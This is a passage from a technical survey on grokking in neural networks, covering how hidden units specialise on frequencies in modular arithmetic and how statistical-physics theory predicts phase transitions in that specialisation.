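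Swaroop found that much of the outcome is already determined when a network has just fitted its training data. He stopped the networks at 99% training accuracy, when they got every held-out pair wrong. He read only the strongest input frequency and the phases from each unit, then replaced the unit's weights with ideal waves of equal amplitude at that frequency. The rebuilt networks got 85% of held-out pairs right. The same procedure applied to random weights gave chance accuracy, about 1%, so the procedure alone does not explain the improvement.

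The rebuilt network imposed the one-frequency form by keeping only each unit's leading wave, whereas units in the real network still contained other waves. The result therefore shows that most units already had a usable leading frequency, with phases roughly in order, but not how strongly that frequency dominated each unit. Accuracy was much lower when the learned wave amplitudes and biases were restored.

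A transformer trained on division modulo 97 gave similar results. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, plotted the activation of selected hidden units as a map over all pairs of numbers. The network fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps and generalised at about step 79,000. At the end of training, the maps had clean, regular patterns, and blurred or partial versions of these were visible well before the network generalised.

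Sheppard and colleagues then added a penalty that made activations easier for a small second network to compress. One version acted on the columns of the activation matrix, each of which is one unit's map, and another acted on the rows. The fastest penalised network generalised about 12 times sooner than the ordinary network, with weight decay used in both. More regular activations can evidently speed up generalisation, but a unit's map can be regular without being limited to one frequency.

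### Units that respond to one example

One-frequency units respond to many inputs, so they would be poor examples of specialisation if it meant responding to as few inputs as possible. A one-frequency squaring unit gives some response to nearly every pair, and a one-frequency ReLU unit is active for about half of them. Other ReLU units can respond to a single pair. For example, a unit with weights of 1 for a = 3 and b = 4, weights of 0 for all other numbers, and a bias of −1 has an activation of 1 for the pair (3, 4) and 0 for all the others. At P = 97, it responds to one pair in 9,409.

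With a suitable readout weight, this unit stores the answer to 3 + 4 and contributes nothing to any other sum. A one-frequency unit responds to far more pairs, but it contributes to sums outside the training set as much as to those in it. IPR correctly ranks the one-frequency unit higher, at 1/2. The memorising unit's weights are a single spike, which contains every frequency in equal amounts, so its IPR is 1/97, the lowest possible value.

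Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, forced networks to contain both kinds of solution by giving some training pairs random wrong answers. No rule predicts those answers, so a network can only memorise them. In one setting they trained squaring networks on half of all pairs, with 35% of the training answers wrong and no regularisation. The networks learned nearly all the wrong answers and still got nearly all the held-out pairs right.

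The IPR scores of the units fell into a high group and a low group. When Doshi and colleagues deleted units in order from the lowest score upwards, the network stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorised but stayed accurate on held-out pairs. When they started from the highest score, the network lost its accuracy on held-out pairs but kept giving the memorised wrong answers. This is strong evidence that the two groups have different functions, because each order of deletion harmed only one ability. Unlike the single-pair unit above, each low-scoring unit probably helps to store many examples.

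With enough weight decay, nearly all the units moved into the high group. The network then gave the correct answers to the training pairs with wrong labels, so its training accuracy settled near 65% while its test accuracy was 100%. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activation, had a similar effect on accuracy, but the low-scoring units remained and the network learned to scale down their outputs. A count of specialised units would not show this change, because it does not measure how much each unit affects the output.

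Units specialised much less clearly in ReLU networks. Liu and Lu trained these networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the training answers wrong, then split each unit's weights into a component at its main frequency and a remainder. A network made from only the main-frequency components was almost perfectly accurate on held-out pairs, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong and the full network performed badly. A network made from the remainders mostly reproduced the wrong training answers.

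Selecting whole units helped far less, whether Liu and Lu ranked them by IPR or by the size of their possible effect on the output. The rule and the memorised examples therefore shared units, and deleting a unit removed some of both. The contrast with Doshi and colleagues may come from the activation function, the amount of noise or both. A good frequency fit doesn't rule out memorisation, because a unit can have a clear main frequency that helps with every sum and still hold a residue that helps with particular training pairs.

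### When the feature has no simple frequency

IPR can identify specialised units in networks trained on addition because their weights are periodic in the input number a. For the task a² + b² modulo P, Gromov's exact solution gives each unit a single frequency in a², with weights cos(2πka²/P + φ). As a function of a, these weights have a Fourier spectrum spread over nearly all frequencies. At P = 97 their IPR is about 0.015, slightly lower than that of random weights, so measuring periodicity in a would not reveal that the unit is specialised.

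Multiplication has the same difficulty. Modulo 7, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so a network could solve the task with waves over this reordered list that would look irregular in the usual order. Liu and Lu found IPR less suitable for ranking units on multiplication, where a measure of each unit's possible effect on the output worked better. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), the number of dominant frequencies tracked grokking well on addition, while the balance between sines and cosines tracked it well on multiplication.

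A low IPR is evidence against only one kind of specialisation, and the experimenter needs to know the task to decide which feature to look for.

### A small group of units takes over

Networks learn a different code for sparse parity, the earlier task of multiplying three hidden bits in a string of 40. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 ReLU units on 1,000 such strings. At intervals, they removed as many units as they could without changing any of the network's predictions, starting with those with the smallest input weights, and counted the units left.

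While the network was only fitting its training data, its predictions depended on a large share of its units. The number of units involved fell by orders of magnitude as the network began to generalise. By the end of training, six units were enough to reproduce the whole network's predictions in three of the five runs, and eight were enough in the other two. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, more than 400 units took part in the solution.

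The numbers of remaining units, 6 and 8, match two ways of computing the product of the three relevant bits. With eight ReLU units, each can detect one of the eight combinations of bits. For example, a unit with weights of 1 on the three bits and a bias of −2 outputs 1 when all three are +1 and 0 otherwise. The readout then adds the outputs of units for combinations whose product is +1 and subtracts the rest. Merrill and colleagues also found a construction with six units. They infer that the networks use something similar, but the match in numbers is indirect evidence, since four units would also suffice and no run ended with four.

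The average weight size of units in the final group matched that of other units until shortly before the transition, then grew rapidly while the weights of most other units shrank. This change was later and more abrupt than the steady growth of frequencies in modular addition. But weight size does not measure direction, and the weights of these units may have turned towards the three relevant bits before they grew.

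A few units in a layer can therefore come to perform the task while the rest fade. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, also predict a mixed state for Gromov's squaring network, in which some units have specialised and others have not.

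## Specialisation as a phase transition

Rubin and colleagues use the physics of phase transitions to predict a state in which some units have specialised and others have not. A phase transition is a sharp change in a large system as some condition varies gradually. It can be abrupt (first-order), like the drop in density when water boils, or continuous (second-order), like the magnetism of iron, which falls smoothly to zero as the iron is heated to a particular temperature. In the theory of neural networks, the system is a layer of hidden units, and the condition is the amount of training data, the noise in training or the number of units.

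### Soft committee machines

Physicists were already studying specialisation in the 1990s, using pairs of networks. A teacher network with fixed random weights supplies the answers, and a student network with the same architecture learns from examples of them. The standard model is the soft committee machine, whose output is a plain sum of its units' activations:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(w_i \cdot x).$$

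Each of the student's N units has a weight vector $w_i$ of length 1, and the input x is a vector of d random numbers. The readout weights are equal and fixed, so the student can learn only by rotating its weight vectors. The teacher's weight vectors $w^*_j$ are orthogonal.

The features in this task are the teacher's units. The overlap $w_i \cdot w^*_j$ is 1 if student unit i is identical to teacher unit j, and 0 if the two are unrelated. In the symmetric (or unspecialised) state, every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. In the specialised state, each student unit is paired with a different teacher unit, and its overlap R with that unit is larger than its overlap S with each of the others. The difference Δ = R − S measures specialisation.

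Suppose the teacher has two units that point along the first two axes. A fully specialised student has the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), in either order, and Δ is 1. In a symmetric student, both vectors might have a component of 0.5 along each of those axes and the rest of their length in directions that don't affect the teacher's output. Then Δ is 0.

A symmetric student can approximate the teacher quite well. When N is large, each of its units has an overlap of only 1/N with each teacher unit, but together these overlaps reproduce the linear part of the teacher's output. With sigmoidal units, the linear part is most of the output, and the error (half the mean squared difference) falls from 0.333 for an untrained student to 0.015. With ReLU units, it falls from 0.341 to 0.091. The remaining error comes from the nonlinear parts of the individual response curves, which the student can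 reproduce only if its units match the teacher's one by one.

### How much data specialisation takes

The theory assumes that training includes random noise and lasts until the network reaches equilibrium, where the probability of each state no longer changes. Specialised states have a lower error, but far more weight settings are symmetric or nearly symmetric. More data or less noise gives the error more influence on the outcome. The number of training examples per student weight is denoted by α, and the inverse of the noise strength by β.

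*Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) analyses the case of very strong noise, where only the product αβ matters. With two sigmoidal units, the transition is continuous. Δ stays at zero until αβ reaches about 23.7, then grows as the square root of the distance beyond that point. With three or more units, the transition is abrupt. For five units, a stable specialised state first appears at αβ = 44.3 and becomes more probable than the symmetric state at 46.6, but the symmetric state remains stable against small disturbances until 62.8.

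A student that starts out symmetric can therefore stay symmetric after specialisation has become more probable, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. In large networks, specialisation becomes the more probable state when αβ reaches about 69, but the symmetric state survives until αβ reaches about 4πN, which grows with the number of units, N. With 100 units and a fixed level of noise, the second threshold takes about 18 times as much data as the first.

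Later that year Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, extended the theory to any level of noise, for networks with very many sigmoidal units. The transition is again abrupt, and the symmetric state stays locally stable however much data the student has. They also trained a student with ten units by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from a few examples at a time. Training repeatedly stalled on plateaus, where at small learning rates the training and test errors agreed well with the theory's predictions for the symmetric and specialised states. This only partly resembles grokking, because the training error stalled along with the test error.

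### Why ReLU units specialise gradually

Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, find a continuous transition in networks with very many ReLU units. It occurs when the number of examples per weight reaches

$$\alpha_c = \frac{2\pi}{\beta} + \frac{\pi - 2}{2}.$$

With β = 5, the threshold is 1.83 examples per weight, and it falls to 0.57 as the noise vanishes. Beyond the threshold, Δ grows from zero as the square root of the distance above it, and the error falls steadily from its plateau of 0.091. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, had already found a continuous transition for any number of ReLU units when the noise is strong.

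The reason is how much a slight degree of specialisation reduces the error. At equilibrium, the network minimises a quantity called the free energy, which combines the error with the scarcity of suitable weight settings. For large N, strong noise and small Δ, the formulas in these papers reduce (apart from a constant) to

$$\text{sigmoidal:}\quad \frac{\Delta^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha\beta}{24\pi}\Delta^3, \qquad\qquad \text{ReLU:}\quad \frac{\Delta^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha\beta}{4\pi}\Delta^2.$$

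The term Δ²/2 raises the free energy because fewer weight settings are specialised. The other term lowers it because specialisation reduces the error. With sigmoidal units, the decrease in free energy grows as the cube of Δ, so for a small enough Δ it is less than the increase, whatever the amount of data. Only a large enough Δ lowers the free energy overall, and the full formula gives a jump in Δ from 0 to about 0.75. With ReLU units, the increase and the decrease both grow as the square of Δ, so once αβ exceeds 2π, even the slightest specialisation lowers the free energy.

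The activation function thus affects how suddenly units specialise, as well as which code they form. Most networks in grokking experiments use ReLU or a similar function, and for these the theory gives little reason to expect units to specialise in a single jump.

Soft committee machine theory may not predict a sharp threshold for modular addition. Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, use a simpler approximation and find that the transition is sharp only if the teacher has few units compared with the number of inputs. Above roughly one teacher unit per thousand inputs, the error falls smoothly as the data increase. Modular addition has 2P one-hot inputs and (P − 1)/2 frequencies, or about one frequency for every four inputs. That ratio is far higher, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

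Unequal readout weights can also spread specialisation out. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) finds a series of specialisation events as the data increase if the teacher's readout weights differ, and a single collective transition if they are equal. A companion analysis of networks with one hidden layer, *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025), describes what the student has learned before any of this happens. Its weight vectors have almost no overlap with those of individual teacher units, but it has recovered certain combinations of them, such as

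$$W^{*\top} V\, W^*,$$

where each row of W* holds one teacher unit's weights and the diagonal matrix V holds the readout weights. If the readout weights are equal, rotating the teacher's unit axes leaves this combination unchanged. The student can therefore learn it, and predict better as a result, without any information about single units.

### A layer that passes through three phases

Rubin and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to two networks that can grok, both with readout weights that also learn. Their first task has a single feature, a direction w* of length 1 in the input space. With z = w* · x, the target is

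$$y = z - 0.3\,(z^3 - 3z),$$

which has a linear part that is easy to learn and a cubic part that is hard. The student has N sigmoidal units. Any number of them can learn the same direction, so specialisation here doesn't divide up the work as it does in a committee machine.

An order parameter is a number that distinguishes the phases of a system. In this theory it is the overlap of one unit's weights with the teacher, Φ = w · w*. Rubin and colleagues replace the influence of all the other units by their average, which leaves a probability for Φ proportional to $e^{-S}$, with

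$$\frac{S}{d} = \frac{\Phi^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{2u}{\pi}\,q\,(b - 2cq)^2, \qquad q = \frac{\Phi^2}{1 + 2\sigma_w^2 + 2\Phi^2}.$$

Here d is the number of inputs, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the typical squared length of a weight vector when there are no data. The numbers b and c measure how much of the linear and cubic parts the network has yet to learn. More data, less noise or fewer units raises u, given by

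$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N},$$

where n is the number of examples, σ² the noise and $\sigma_a^2$ sets the size of the readout weights.

The first term of S comes from weight decay and favours units with no overlap. The second comes from the remaining error and favours units that help to reduce it. Units collect around the lowest minimum of S, and the factor d makes this preference very strong. With 150 inputs, a minimum that is higher by 0.1 in S/d holds about one unit for every three million in the lowest one, if the two are equally wide.

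For small u there is only one valley, at Φ = 0. Each unit's overlap is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, as it would be without training. But as the network learns, the second term makes the valley shallower along w*, which widens the bell curve. This first phase, called Gaussian feature learning, is enough to change the similarity matrix.

The kernel can adapt to the task without any unit specialising. For example, suppose each unit outputs w · x, and the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with the first component along w*. If the weights have a variance of 1 in both directions, the average product of activations is 1 − 1 = 0. If training raises the variance along w* to 4, the average becomes 4 − 1 = 3, and the cosine similarity rises from 0 to 3/5. The inputs have become similar because they agree along the direction that matters for the task. Yet the units still form a single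 group with random overlaps, some positive and some negative, and none has aligned with the teacher.

When u reaches about 30, two more valleys, near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1, become as deep as the central one. In this mixed phase, some units settle in the new valleys, with weights that follow the teacher's direction or its opposite. These units reduce the remaining error, which weakens the pull on the others and keeps them from all following at once. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing water vapour, where each droplet that forms relieves the pressure that would produce more. As u increases, the valleys stay equally deep and the proportion of units in the outer two rises, so the layer can change gradually even though each unit has to jump from one valley to another.

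In the last phase, the outer valleys are deeper and nearly every unit has specialised. These units all align with the same direction, up to sign, so the code is highly redundant.

### Tests on trained networks

To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks to equilibrium. They started with 700 units, 3,000 examples and 150 inputs, and repeated the experiment with smaller and larger networks, scaling the data to match. The theory predicts how often a unit has each overlap, including the rare units near Φ = 1. The measured frequencies matched these predictions well, and more closely in larger networks.

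The networks began to learn the cubic part at a noise level σ² of about 0.18, and the change was sharper in larger networks, as expected at a phase transition. The networks were trained at only five noise levels, from 0.1 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05, so the measurements alone place the change between 0.15 and 0.2.

Specialisation also greatly reduced the amount of data needed. Learning the cubic part would take about 500,000 examples with the fixed kernel of an infinitely wide network, but these networks learned it from 3,000. A unit that has learned the teacher's direction from the easy linear part can use the same direction for the cubic part.

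For modular addition, the theory uses Gromov's network of squaring units, and the feature is a frequency. Let A and B be the strengths of one frequency in a unit's weights for the first and second number. Then

$$\frac{S}{P} = \tfrac12 (A^2 + B^2) - u\,a^2 A^2 B^2 + \text{an extra penalty},$$

where a is the fraction of the target that the network has yet to learn, and u again increases as the noise falls. A wave in the weights for only one of the numbers brings no gain. If A and B are both 0.1, the cost is 0.01 and the gain is only 0.0001 times ua². As with sigmoidal committee machines, a small change doesn't lower the total, so the transition has to be abrupt.

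For P = 401 and 1,000 units, Rubin and colleagues calculate that the mixed phase begins when the noise σ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range, the unlearned fraction of the target drops from nearly 100% to about 70%. They got these figures by solving the equations numerically, without training any networks. The extra penalty on the sixth power of the wave strengths is a mathematical convenience that ordinary training doesn't include.

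The calculation treats each frequency separately, so it allows a unit to carry several. Taken literally, it implies that every unit carries every frequency in the last phase, unlike the one-frequency units in trained networks. The theory explains why a wave should appear abruptly in a unit, but not why that unit ends up with only one frequency.

### How many units specialise

The last phase, in which all units lock on, depends on very small readout weights, which force the features to do more of the work. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, consider sigmoidal networks with readout weights of the usual size, again with a cubic target. They estimate that a solution with M specialised units has a cost of roughly

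$$M d + \frac{N}{M}.$$

The first term is the penalty for aligning M units with the feature, and the second is the penalty for producing the whole output from only those units. The total is smallest at $M = \sqrt{N/d}$. By this estimate, a layer of 10,000 units with 100 inputs would have only about ten specialised units, up to a constant factor. In trained networks, the number of specialised units grew in proportion to $\sqrt{N/d}$, as predicted.

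Replacing the other units with their average can also hide how unequal the units become. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) applied a theory of this type to ReLU networks learning sparse parity. The theory predicted fairly well how much data the networks needed before they started to learn the rule, but the test error then fell much faster than predicted. In the trained networks, a few units were strongly aligned with the target while most were not. The theory matched the measured error closely once it allowed the variance of the weights to differ between inputs, so that the relevant inputs could gain larger weights.

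### From equilibrium to a delay in training

The three-phase theory describes networks at equilibrium and compares them as noise, data or width varies, rather than following them through training. It also replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. For modular addition, it uses the whole table as the training set, so there are no held-out pairs.

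Rubin and colleagues therefore trained 50 networks at each of three widths on just 600 examples of the first task, with a larger cubic part. In networks with 2,800 units, the overlaps formed a single group around zero. Extra groups appeared with 1,400 units and became more prominent with 700. In the narrowest networks, the test loss stayed level or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply, so specialised units and delayed generalisation occurred in the same networks. But they compared overlaps between widths, not between stages of training, so the results don't establish that units specialised when the test loss fell.

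*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) connects a data threshold to a delay more directly. In its example, the target depends on the size, but not the sign, of the input's component along one hidden direction. With 5,000 input dimensions, the predicted threshold for feature learning was about six training examples per dimension. At five per dimension, the network never found the direction. At 15, it overfitted first and found the direction later, and at 50 it learned quickly with almost no gap between training and test error. The delay grew as the amount of data fell towards the threshold. A transition in the amount of data can therefore appear as grokking in a single run when the run has only slightly more data than it needs.

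### Finite-size tests

A steep curve from networks of one size is weak evidence for a phase transition, because a smooth change can also be steep. Physicists test for a transition by comparing systems of increasing size. At a real transition, the change becomes sharper and fluctuations keep growing as size increases, and the curves of suitable statistics for different sizes cross at nearly the same point.

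Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied these tests to a small transformer learning modular addition. They took P as the size of the system and varied the share of pairs used for training. A first set of runs covered 13 primes from 53 to 251, and a second covered six primes up to 397 at closely spaced training shares near the suspected transition. Each setting had 50 random seeds. Their order parameter compares the variance of the hidden activations in the five largest directions with the variance in all the others:

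$$m = \ln\frac{\text{variance in the top five directions}}{\text{variance in the rest}}.$$

If the top five directions hold 80% of the variance, m is 1.4, and if they hold 99%, it is 4.6. Bi and colleagues averaged m over the end of each run, so they too compared finished networks and did not follow the change during training.

The rise in m became sharper as P increased. The curves of a statistic based on the spread of m across seeds crossed at a training share of about 39% in the first set and 42% in the second. The largest fluctuations between seeds also grew with P, and a power law fitted this growth better than a curve that levels off. The difference on the Akaike information criterion, a score for comparing fits, was 11.4 points in the first set and 16.8 in the second. Differences above 10 usually count as strong evidence.

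These results favour a real transition, at least over the one type of smooth change Bi and colleagues tested. The range of sizes is modest, since the largest prime is less than eight times the smallest. The transformer's width also stayed at 128, so limited capacity could affect the results for large P.

Whether the transition is abrupt or continuous remains open. In the first set of runs, the lowest value of the crossing statistic, extrapolated to very large P, was close to zero, which suggests a continuous transition. In the second set it was clearly negative (−0.67), as might be expected of an abrupt one. But an abrupt transition should also split the seeds into two groups, one with low values of m and one with high values, and Bi and colleagues found only one group.

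The single group is not strong evidence against the mixed phase. In that phase, every network contains both specialised and unspecialised units, in proportions that are similar across networks, so a measure of the whole network could easily have a single peak. Like effective dimension, the order parameter can't show whether any unit has specialised. A direct test would plot the overlaps or wave strengths of individual units in networks of increasing size and check whether the values separate into two groups.

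## How training makes units learn different features

The equilibrium theory of Rubin and colleagues predicts which states a layer settles into, but not how training reaches them or why a unit ends up with only one frequency. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, explains both by tracking the gradient during training. He divides grokking into three stages. First the readout fits random hidden features, then each unit learns a feature independently of the others, and finally units with similar activations begin to affect one another.

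### The error that the readout leaves

Tian uses the same network layout as Gromov and writes M for the modulus. Training begins with lazy learning, in which the readout memorises the training pairs using nearly random activations.

The hidden layer then learns from whatever error the readout leaves. Let $H_c$ be the centred activation matrix. Let Y have a row for each training pair and a column for each possible answer, with a 1 at the right answer and 0 elsewhere, and let $\tilde Y$ be Y after centring each column. For squared loss and weight decay of strength η, the best readout leaves the error

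$$\eta\,(H_c H_c^\top + \eta I)^{-1}\,\tilde Y.$$

Without weight decay, a readout with enough units fits every pair exactly, so the error falls to zero and the hidden layer receives no gradient. Weight decay keeps the outputs slightly short of their targets, and the theory of Pracher and colleagues depends on this same shortfall.

In a wide layer with random weights, the gradient that reaches the activations is roughly proportional to

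$$\eta\,\tilde Y \tilde Y^\top H_c.$$

Each column of this matrix depends on only one unit's activations. The column's entry for a training pair is large if the unit already responds strongly to the training pairs with the same answer. The gradient therefore raises the unit's activation for answers that already produce a stronger response by chance and lowers it for the others, so small chance differences grow.

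The gradient is proportional to the weight decay η, so halving η should double the grokking delay. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* reports measurements close to this prediction. The gradient also shrinks as the layer gets wider, and an infinitely wide layer learns no features.

The same signal appears briefly at the start of training, before the readout has fitted the data, if the initial readout weights are small. Tian argues that Gromov's networks could grok without weight decay because a large learning rate let the hidden units learn from this early signal before it faded. He also set the initial readout weights to zero, which removes the noise from the signal. Features then formed sooner, up to ten times sooner in deeper networks. The early signal may also explain why Chou and colleagues saw encoders improve well before test accuracy rose.

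### The energy function and its maxima

Following this gradient is the same as climbing a function of the unit's own weights, which Tian calls its energy:

$$\mathcal{E}(w) = \tfrac12 \left\lVert \tilde Y^\top \sigma(Xw) \right\rVert^2.$$

Here w contains the unit's 2M input weights, and the rows of X are the one-hot inputs for the training pairs. Xw gives the unit's total input for each pair, and the activation function σ turns it into the unit's column of the activation matrix. Multiplying that column by $\tilde Y^\top$ gives, for each answer, the unit's total activation over the pairs with that answer minus the total expected if the unit responded equally to all answers. The energy is half the sum of the squares of these differences.

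Suppose M = 3 and a squaring unit has weights (0.58, −0.29, −0.29) for each of the two numbers, which is a cosine of frequency 1. Over the nine pairs, its total activation is 2 for pairs that sum to 0, and 0.5 for each of the other two answers. The average total is 1, so the differences from it are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the energy, half the sum of their squares, is 0.75. A unit with the same total for every answer has zero energy, however strongly it responds to particular pairs. A linear unit trained on the full table always has zero energy, because its inputs add up to the same total for every answer.

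Larger weights always give a squaring unit more energy, so Tian fixes the length of w at 1, on the grounds that weight decay limits the weights. Let $c_k$ be the share of the unit's squared weight at frequency k, divided equally between its weights for a and b. On the full table, the energy is then proportional to

$$\sum_k c_k^2, \qquad \text{where } \sum_k c_k = 1.$$

A unit with one frequency scores 1, a 90–10 mixture of two scores 0.82, and an even mixture scores 0.5. Moving weight from a weaker frequency to a stronger one always raises the energy. Tian proves that for odd M the only local maxima are single frequencies, all equally high, so the starting weights determine which one a unit reaches. The frequencies share a fixed amount of weight, unlike in the theory of Rubin and colleagues, so one can grow only if others shrink.

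Shifting either input wave sideways doesn't change the energy, so units can learn the same frequency with different phases. The unwanted terms can't cancel without these different phases.

The energy function also applies to other groups (sets with an operation that can be undone, such as permutations). Its maxima then correspond to the matrix representations that Jeong and colleagues used, and smaller matrices have higher maxima. For permutations of five objects, the even-odd distinction uses 1 × 1 matrices, and its maximum is four times as high as that of the 4 × 4 matrices that solve the task. This may be why Jeong and colleagues' networks relied on the even-odd distinction for so much of the delay.

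Tian also calculates that 2M − 2 units are enough to reproduce the targets exactly for modular addition, whereas storing every pair separately would take M². With M = 71, that is 140 units instead of 5,041. The theorem assumes complex-valued weights and enough variety among the units at each frequency. With real weights, the units have to depart slightly from the maxima, which Tian expects to happen once they interact. Getting the answers right takes fewer units than reproducing the targets, because the right answer only has to score highest. For M = 97, the formula gives 192 units, but Swaroop's hand-built networks were almost perfect with 128.

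### How one frequency wins within a unit

A similar competition can arise without a fixed weight length. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, analyse networks with small initial weights and cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. Their equations treat each frequency in each unit separately. If a frequency has the same strength x in all three sets of the unit's weights (for a, for b and for the answer) and the phases are aligned, the equations reduce to

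$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Cx^2 - \lambda x,$$

where λ is the weight decay and C depends on the data. Growth depends on the square of x but decay only on x, so a frequency survives only if it starts above λ/C. With C = 1 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1. A frequency that starts at 0.08 dies out. One that starts at 0.15 grows faster and faster until, at about t = 11, it is too large for the approximation. By then, a rival that started at 0.12 has reached only 0.2.

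If no frequency in a unit passes the threshold, the whole unit fades. Wang and colleagues saw this in networks trained on 80% of all pairs, with 10% of the training answers replaced by random ones. Most units shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had one dominant frequency. The amount of weight decay determined what the network learned:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fitted all training answers, including the wrong ones, but got no held-out pairs right |
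| 0.0001 | Learned the rule and nearly all the wrong answers |
| 0.0005 | Learned the rule and forgot the wrong answers |
| 0.001 | Did not converge |

He et al. avoid the competition in their proof by starting each unit with a single frequency. The proof therefore explains how that frequency grows and how its phases align, but not how training selects it.

The data can also affect which frequencies a network learns first. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the inputs for addition modulo 20 were shifted copies of a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A network of 18 squaring units learned the three frequencies one after another, strongest first, and the units at each frequency had different phases. One-hot inputs, which most grokking experiments use, don't favour any frequency in this way.

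### Too few examples

Energy depends on the training set, so removing pairs changes its maxima. Tian proves that about M log M randomly chosen pairs are enough to keep the single-frequency maxima with high probability. This is about log M / M of all M² pairs, a share that shrinks as the modulus M grows. In his experiments with networks of 2,048 units, the required share fell as predicted.

The theorem gives only the rate at which the required number of training pairs grows, so the actual number may be several times larger than M log M. For M = 127, M log M is about 615, but with 3,225 training pairs the outcome still depended on the learning rate. The theorem also predicts that the required share of training pairs falls as M grows. This seems to conflict with the finite-size tests of Bi and colleagues, who found the transition at nearly the same training share for every modulus, but their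 transformer may have gone through a different transition.

To show that a narrow sample can produce memorising units, Tian takes the extreme case in which all the training pairs have the same answer. (The labels have to stay uncentred here, because centring a column of identical values gives zero.) The optimum then depends on the activation function. Suppose the sample contains two pairs with no number in common, one making up 60% of the examples and the other 40%. A unit with weights of length 1 can have an input of 1.41 for one pair and 0 for the other, or 1 for both:

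| Unit's response | Average activation, squaring unit | Average activation, ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the commoner pair | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Equally to both pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The squaring unit does best by responding only to the most common pair, which Tian calls focused memorisation. The ReLU unit does better by spreading its weights over all the pairs, with larger weights for more common ones. Training therefore doesn't push either unit to learn a wave.

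Real training sets fall between this extreme and the full table, and may have both generalising and memorising maxima. With M = 127 and 20% of the pairs used for training, networks reached single-frequency solutions at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but memorising solutions with much higher energy at 0.005. According to Tian, small steps keep a unit near a generalising maximum, while large steps can carry it past that to a higher maximum that does not generalise.

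Tian suggests that very long training on scarce data could have the same effect, which might explain the late loss of generalisation that Prakash and Martin saw. But a unit that only climbs its energy can't leave a local maximum, so the effect would require noise, large steps or a change in the energy function.

These memorising units also differ from the memorisation at the start of grokking, when no unit has yet learned to store anything.

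### Two units with similar activations

If every unit climbed its own energy function to the end, nothing would stop many of them from learning the same frequency while others went unlearned. Interactions between units depend on a matrix that the approximation above treats as a multiple of the identity:

$$B = (H_c^\top H_c + \eta I)^{-1}.$$

With B restored, the gradient for unit j uses column j of $H_cB$ instead of the unit's own activations. That column is a weighted sum of all the units' activations, with weights from column j of B.

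Take a layer of two units with centred activations $f_1$ and $f_2$, each of length 1, and a dot product of 0.8 between them. With η = 0.2,

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1 \\ -1 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient for the first unit now uses $1.5f_1 - f_2$, and the gradient for the second uses $1.5f_2 - f_1$. If $f_1$ is (1, 0) and $f_2$ is (0.8, 0.6), these vectors are (0.7, −0.6) and (0.2, 0.9). Leaving aside the labels, which also shape the gradient, a step of 0.1 along these vectors lowers the cosine similarity of the two units from 0.8 to 0.73. Without the off-diagonal entries, each unit would grow along its own direction and the similarity would stay at 0.8. If the dot product were −0.8 instead, the off-diagonal entries would be +1, and the step would also bring the similarity closer to zero.

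In a larger layer, Tian's rule is that the entry of B for units j and l has the opposite sign to

$$f_j^\top P_{-jl}\, f_l,$$

where $P_{-jl}$ removes most of what the remaining units already account for. Similarity matters here only to the extent that other units do not share it.

Repulsion does not guarantee that two units learn different features. Exact copies receive the same gradient, so they never separate. Two squaring units with the same frequency can also have uncorrelated activations over the full table if the phase of one input wave differs between them by a quarter of a cycle. Repulsion can therefore change the units' phases while leaving them with the same frequency.

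A second effect directs learning to frequencies the layer has not yet learned. For M = 7, the target is a sum of three waves, one for each frequency. Once the layer has learned frequencies 1 and 2, the readout can produce those parts of the target, and the remaining error is a wave of frequency 3. Tian proves that, for squaring units, the energy function then has maxima only at the frequencies not yet learned. This result matches the behaviour of one-layer perceptrons, which use every available frequency, better than that of transformers, which use only a few.

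The optimiser can help spread units over the frequencies. If each unit learns one of the 35 frequencies for M = 71 at random, covering them all takes about 145 units on average. Muon, an optimiser that makes the update equally large in every direction of a weight matrix, weakens directions that many units already share. In Tian's simplified model, where units learn one after another, Muon brings the number needed down towards 35 under favourable starting conditions.

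### The run with modulus 71

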